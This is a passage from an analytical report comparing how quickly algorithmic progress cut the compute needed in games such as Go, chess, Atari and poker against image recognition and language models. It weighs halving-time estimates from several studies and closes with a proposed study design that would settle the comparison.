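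Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, averages several estimates into one rate. The falling price of running language models gets half the weight. Text prediction, ImageNet and the part of Gundlach and colleagues' gains that doesn't depend on scale get a sixth each:

1/2 × 1.17 + 1/6 × (0.99 + 0.92 + 0.09) ≈ 0.92

These are continuous growth rates per year, so their average corresponds to a halving time of 9 months. The rate of 0.09 is far below the others because Tadepalli leaves out the scale-dependent changes, which account for a factor of 2,700 in the total saving of 6,930×. Using the whole saving would shorten the pooled halving time to 8 months, and giving the original four rates equal weight would lengthen it to between 10 and 11 months. The price data cover only April 2024 to November 2025, but the other estimates cover about a decade.

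The pool contains no games, but the same paper lists estimates for chess, vision and language of how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The central values are 0.83 for chess, about 1.2 for vision and 1.9 for language. By this measure, chess improved least relative to research effort, though the range for vision overlaps the ranges for both chess and language.

The choice of effort measure could also affect this order. *Estimating Idea Production*, the source of the chess value, explains that one could count only the people working on leading chess engines or everyone working on game-playing programs. In a young field, the narrow count usually grows much faster because it starts from a smaller base. Faster growth in effort makes the return on that effort look lower for the same progress. It can also shorten a field's halving time, even if better algorithms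 are no easier to find there.

### Two systems a year apart

Hernandez and Brown estimate that AlphaZero needed 8 times less compute than AlphaGo Zero, and that the Transformer needed 9 times less than GNMT. They treat both intervals as one year, which gives halving times of 4.0 months for Go and 3.8 months for translation. Translation is the closest match to the Go estimate, so this comparison doesn't show that games improved faster.

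With more exact dates, translation improved slightly faster than Go, with a halving time of just under 3 months against 4.6 months. The operation counts for the 3-day version of AlphaGo Zero suggest that AlphaZero saved no compute, in which case translation's lead would be larger.

Hernandez and Brown expected similar rates of progress on image recognition, language and games, though they weren't confident. They limited this guess to tasks that had attracted heavy investment and where people agreed progress had been large.

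### Frontier lines over similar years

Halving times for Atari were 10 to 18 months from 2015 to 2020, compared with 16 months for ImageNet from 2012 to 2019. Dorner calls the Atari rates comparable to those in deep learning generally. However, Dorner's trend line, unlike the one for ImageNet, includes publications that set no record.

Applying Dorner's rule to the networks that Hernandez and Brown tested, with one measurement per paper, still gives a doubling time of about 16 months for the full period. Starting with papers from December 2015, it gives 10 to 11 months, because the record did not improve for over a year and then fell quickly. ImageNet is therefore at the fast end of the Atari range when the rule is the same and the years are nearly the same.

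Dorner's alternative fits, which use only new records, give doubling times of 6.5, 8.2 and 14 months for three of the Atari targets, compared with 16 months for ImageNet. The fourth target's doubling time of 1.2 months is based on a single change in the record. This is some evidence that games improved faster, but these fits ignore long periods without a new record, and Dorner found no improvement on the full set of Atari games after 2018.

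The resources also differ. If the compute used per frame doubled every 40 months, as in the earlier calculation for DQN's successors, the conversion is

1 / halving time in compute = 1 / halving time in frames − 1/40

The main Atari range then becomes 13 to 32 months, and the range from new records alone 8 to 22 months. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has published the compute per frame for the whole series. Language also overlaps with both ranges, since its frontier lines from 2019 to 2023 run from 6 to 15 months in the original analysis.

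### Fitted models, and the missing one for games

Fitted scaling models give a halving time for the compute needed of about 9 months for ImageNet and 8.4 months for text prediction in the original analysis. A search found no similar model for any game that includes both compute and date in the equation. In such a model, the halving time in years would be the Elo points gained per doubling of compute divided by the Elo points gained per year from better algorithms.

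Thompson and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points in chess and 246 in Go, but they included no term for the date. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) cites fits of Elo against training compute in three smaller board games, Hex, Pentago and Connect Four. It also notes that a linear relationship between Elo and the logarithm of compute is equivalent to a power law between compute and the odds of winning. Scaling laws for language are also power laws, so a matching study of games faces no obvious mathematical obstacle.

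In chess, the result might depend heavily on how many rating points a doubling of computing power is worth. Programs in Thompson and colleagues' data gained an average of 37.6 points a year, while their computing power doubled 0.465 times a year. If each doubling is worth 60 points, added computing power accounts for 28 of the yearly points and better algorithms for the other 10, so algorithms halve the compute needed about every six years. If a doubling is worth 40 points, the halving time is about two years. A full fit would have to estimate the value of a doubling from programs whose hardware and algorithms improved together, which makes the two effects hard to separate. The vision and language fits have the same problem.

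The nearest published counterpart is the series of Stockfish ratings in *Estimating Idea Production*. All versions run on equal hardware, so converting the ratings needs no regression on compute. *Estimating Idea Production* models progress as a steady upward drift with random fluctuations and occasional jumps, such as the one from neural evaluation in 2020. Stockfish's halving time of 19 months is about twice the fitted values for vision and language, but it falls within the interval for vision and the wider of the two intervals for language.

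### Old methods run again

Rerunning old methods shows that the compute needed halved every 19 months for Stockfish between 2013 and 2021, compared with every 10 to 11 months for language models between 2012 and 2023. But the Stockfish games lasted 30 seconds or less, while the language figure comes from extrapolating small experiments to very large training runs. At around 10¹⁸ operations, close to the scale of the experiments, Gundlach and colleagues' method gives an improvement of 1.58× a year for language models, or a halving time of 18 months, which is almost the same as Stockfish's.

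More compute shortens the halving time in both chess and language. From Stockfish 14 to 17, the halving time was 15 months in short games and 9 to 10 months in longer ones, which is close to the extrapolated result for language. This match is partly luck, since there is no natural way to equate a chess engine's thinking time with the size of a training run. Still, it shows that two fields can appear to differ by a factor of two only because researchers tested one of them at a larger scale.

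Growing compute budgets may explain most of the measured progress in language, as Gundlach and colleagues argue. Two fields could therefore adopt equally good ideas in the same years and still have different halving times, if one increased its budgets faster and gained more from methods that work best at scale. A fair comparison should match the growth in compute as well as the dates.

### How short periods change the rate

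Go's 8× saving is three halvings. If nobody had improved on AlphaZero at all, the average halving time would have risen to 16 months by four years after AlphaGo Zero:

48 months / 3 halvings = 16 months

Dota 2's 5× saving equals 2.3 halvings of compute, so if the saving had stayed at 5×, the average halving time would have reached 16 months after just over three years. The table shows the same calculation for other savings.

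| Comparison | Saving | Halvings | Time until the average reaches 16 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five to Rerun | 5× | 2.3 | 3.1 years |
| AlphaGo Zero to AlphaZero | 8× | 3.0 | 4.0 years |
| GNMT to Transformer | 9× | 3.2 | 4.2 years |
| ELF OpenGo to KataGo | 50× | 5.6 | 7.5 years |
| Agent57 to MEME, in frames | 200× | 7.6 | 10 years |
| Baby Tartanian8 to Modicum | 2,900× | 11.5 | 15 years |

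Adding years without progress to the period would most easily lower the rates for the two most quoted game figures. The savings in the last three rows are much larger, and a few such years would not lower their rates to ImageNet's.

Hernandez and Brown used similar arithmetic to argue the opposite point, that a further 3× for Go and 5× for Dota 2 over five years would keep both ahead of ImageNet. The figure for Go is right, because 8 × 3 is 24, slightly more than the 23-fold saving that ImageNet's 16-month halving time gives over six years. For Dota 2, a further 3× would have been enough. Go probably achieved its further 3×, because KataGo's techniques alone gave about 9× within a year and a half of AlphaZero. No later estimate of the saving at a fixed level of play seems to be available for Dota 2.

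The same test also works in reverse, by treating each step in the ImageNet record as if it were the only evidence:

| Step | Months | Saving | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to GoogLeNet | 27 | 4.3× | 13 months |
| GoogLeNet to MobileNet | 31 | 2.6× | 23 months |
| MobileNet to ShuffleNet | 3 | 1.9× | 3 months |
| ShuffleNet to ShuffleNet v2 | 11 | 1.2× | 43 months |
| ShuffleNet v2 to EfficientNet | 11 | 1.8× | 13 months |

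The largest step, from AlexNet to GoogLeNet, was only slightly faster than the long-run average. The step from MobileNet to ShuffleNet was faster than the published rate for Go. Batch normalization gives a still shorter halving time of about 40 days, because its 14× saving over a version of GoogLeNet came only five months after GoogLeNet appeared. That is close to the 38 days for Dota 2 when the interval is taken as three months, and each figure compares two systems from one company.

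Language models also have an extreme case, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Grok 4 and GPT-5 were released a month apart and differed fivefold in compute, which would give a halving time of 13 days, half that of Dota 2.

### The case that games were faster

The best evidence that games improved faster comes from the years after their first landmark systems, when KataGo cut the resources needed by a factor of about 50, MEME by about 200 and Modicum by about 2,900. Vision and language have few savings this large over such short periods, unless one counts recent benchmark comparisons.

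Progress was also faster in Go than on ImageNet in a fairly close comparison. Between December 2017 and May 2019, the compute needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy fell about 2.1-fold, from ShuffleNet to EfficientNet. In roughly the same months, KataGo's four general techniques cut the compute needed in Go 3.6-fold, and all six of its techniques together cut it 9.1-fold. Both comparisons used new training runs, so the quality of someone else's older system can't explain the difference.

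Fixed rules, a clear measure of success and unlimited data from self-play are good reasons to expect games to improve quickly. Published halving times leave out the progress that first made a capability possible, which Hernandez and Brown think is usually larger than the later gains. But they also leave out the progress that led to AlexNet and the first neural translation systems, so the omission doesn't show that games gained more.

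Some of the compute savings after a landmark system probably reflect waste in that system, as with OpenAI Five and ELF OpenGo. Agent57 and Baby Tartanian8 were built to reach a milestone or a win rate rather than to be efficient, so their successors had plenty of room to use less compute.

Rapid early progress also occurs outside games. In DAWNBench, the CIFAR-10 contest, and the NanoGPT speedrun, halving times rose roughly sixfold or more after the early phase. Chess, which has a much longer record than the other games, improved at ordinary rates. The Go and poker comparisons may therefore capture only the first, fast phase.

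Selective reporting is harder to correct for. A research group that reaches an old result with 200 times less data will write a paper about it, but one that saves nothing usually won't. Dorner acknowledges a related bias, which is that popular benchmarks are probably the ones on which progress continued. The ImageNet study partly avoids the problem because ten of its 16 networks set no record. Go and poker have no comparable list that includes programs that saved no compute.

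Narrow targets also affect the measured rate of improvement. Go-specific techniques account for a factor of 2.6 of KataGo's 9.1× reduction in compute. In Atari, MEME's halving time ranges from more than 9 months to about 3, depending only on the game chosen. ImageNet is also a narrow target, but its rate covers seven years of work by many groups.

After these corrections, Go still seems likely to have improved faster than ImageNet for a year or two after AlphaZero. Chess and the longer Atari comparisons show no similar advantage. The poker saving is too large to dismiss, but it comes from a single pair of programs, so it is weak evidence of the game's long-run rate.

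### A study that would settle the question

Researchers could answer this question much better by rerunning old and new methods in several fields under one plan, with the tasks, targets and years chosen before they see any compute savings. A reasonable set would be chess, Go, Atari, poker, image recognition and text prediction from 2015 to 2023, with an easy and a hard target for each. They would test the leading published methods from every year, including years without a new record.

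The researchers would count all the operations needed to reach the target, including those for self-play and preparing training data. For game programs, they would report training compute and search compute separately, then add them for a stated number of games. Otherwise, a program could appear to save compute by moving work from play to preparation, as Stockfish did, or from preparation to play, as Modicum did.

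Old and new methods would get the same tuning budget. This is probably the most important condition, since retuning Rainbow improved its sample efficiency more than tenfold, and changing the learning-rate schedule often improved ImageNet efficiency by 2 to 4×. Dorner proposed repeating the Atari study in this way, with new training runs and settings tuned to save data. To limit the work, Dorner suggested using only methods that are easy to reproduce or that did well in the original study.

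Researchers would also need to test each method at several amounts of compute to see whether its saving grows with scale. They could then compare fields at the same growth in compute, which would address the problem that Gundlach and colleagues raise. They could also run tests on small board games such as Hex and Connect Four, where training takes little enough compute to repeat with many versions of the same system.

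A long period would make the result much less sensitive to measurement errors. Over eight years, a halving time of 16 months gives a 64-fold saving, and one of 8 months gives a 4,096-fold saving. If the researchers mismeasured the 64-fold saving by a factor of two, they would calculate a halving time between 14 and 19 months, so they could still tell the two rates apart. An 8-fold saving over one year gives a halving time of 4 months, but with the same error they could calculate anything between 3 and 6 months.

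Much of this would be easier if developers published more data from their original experiments. Hernandez and Brown ask for learning curves and training compute, and Dorner asks for the number of samples needed to reach scores that earlier papers used. With both, later researchers could calculate savings at a fixed target without retraining every old system.
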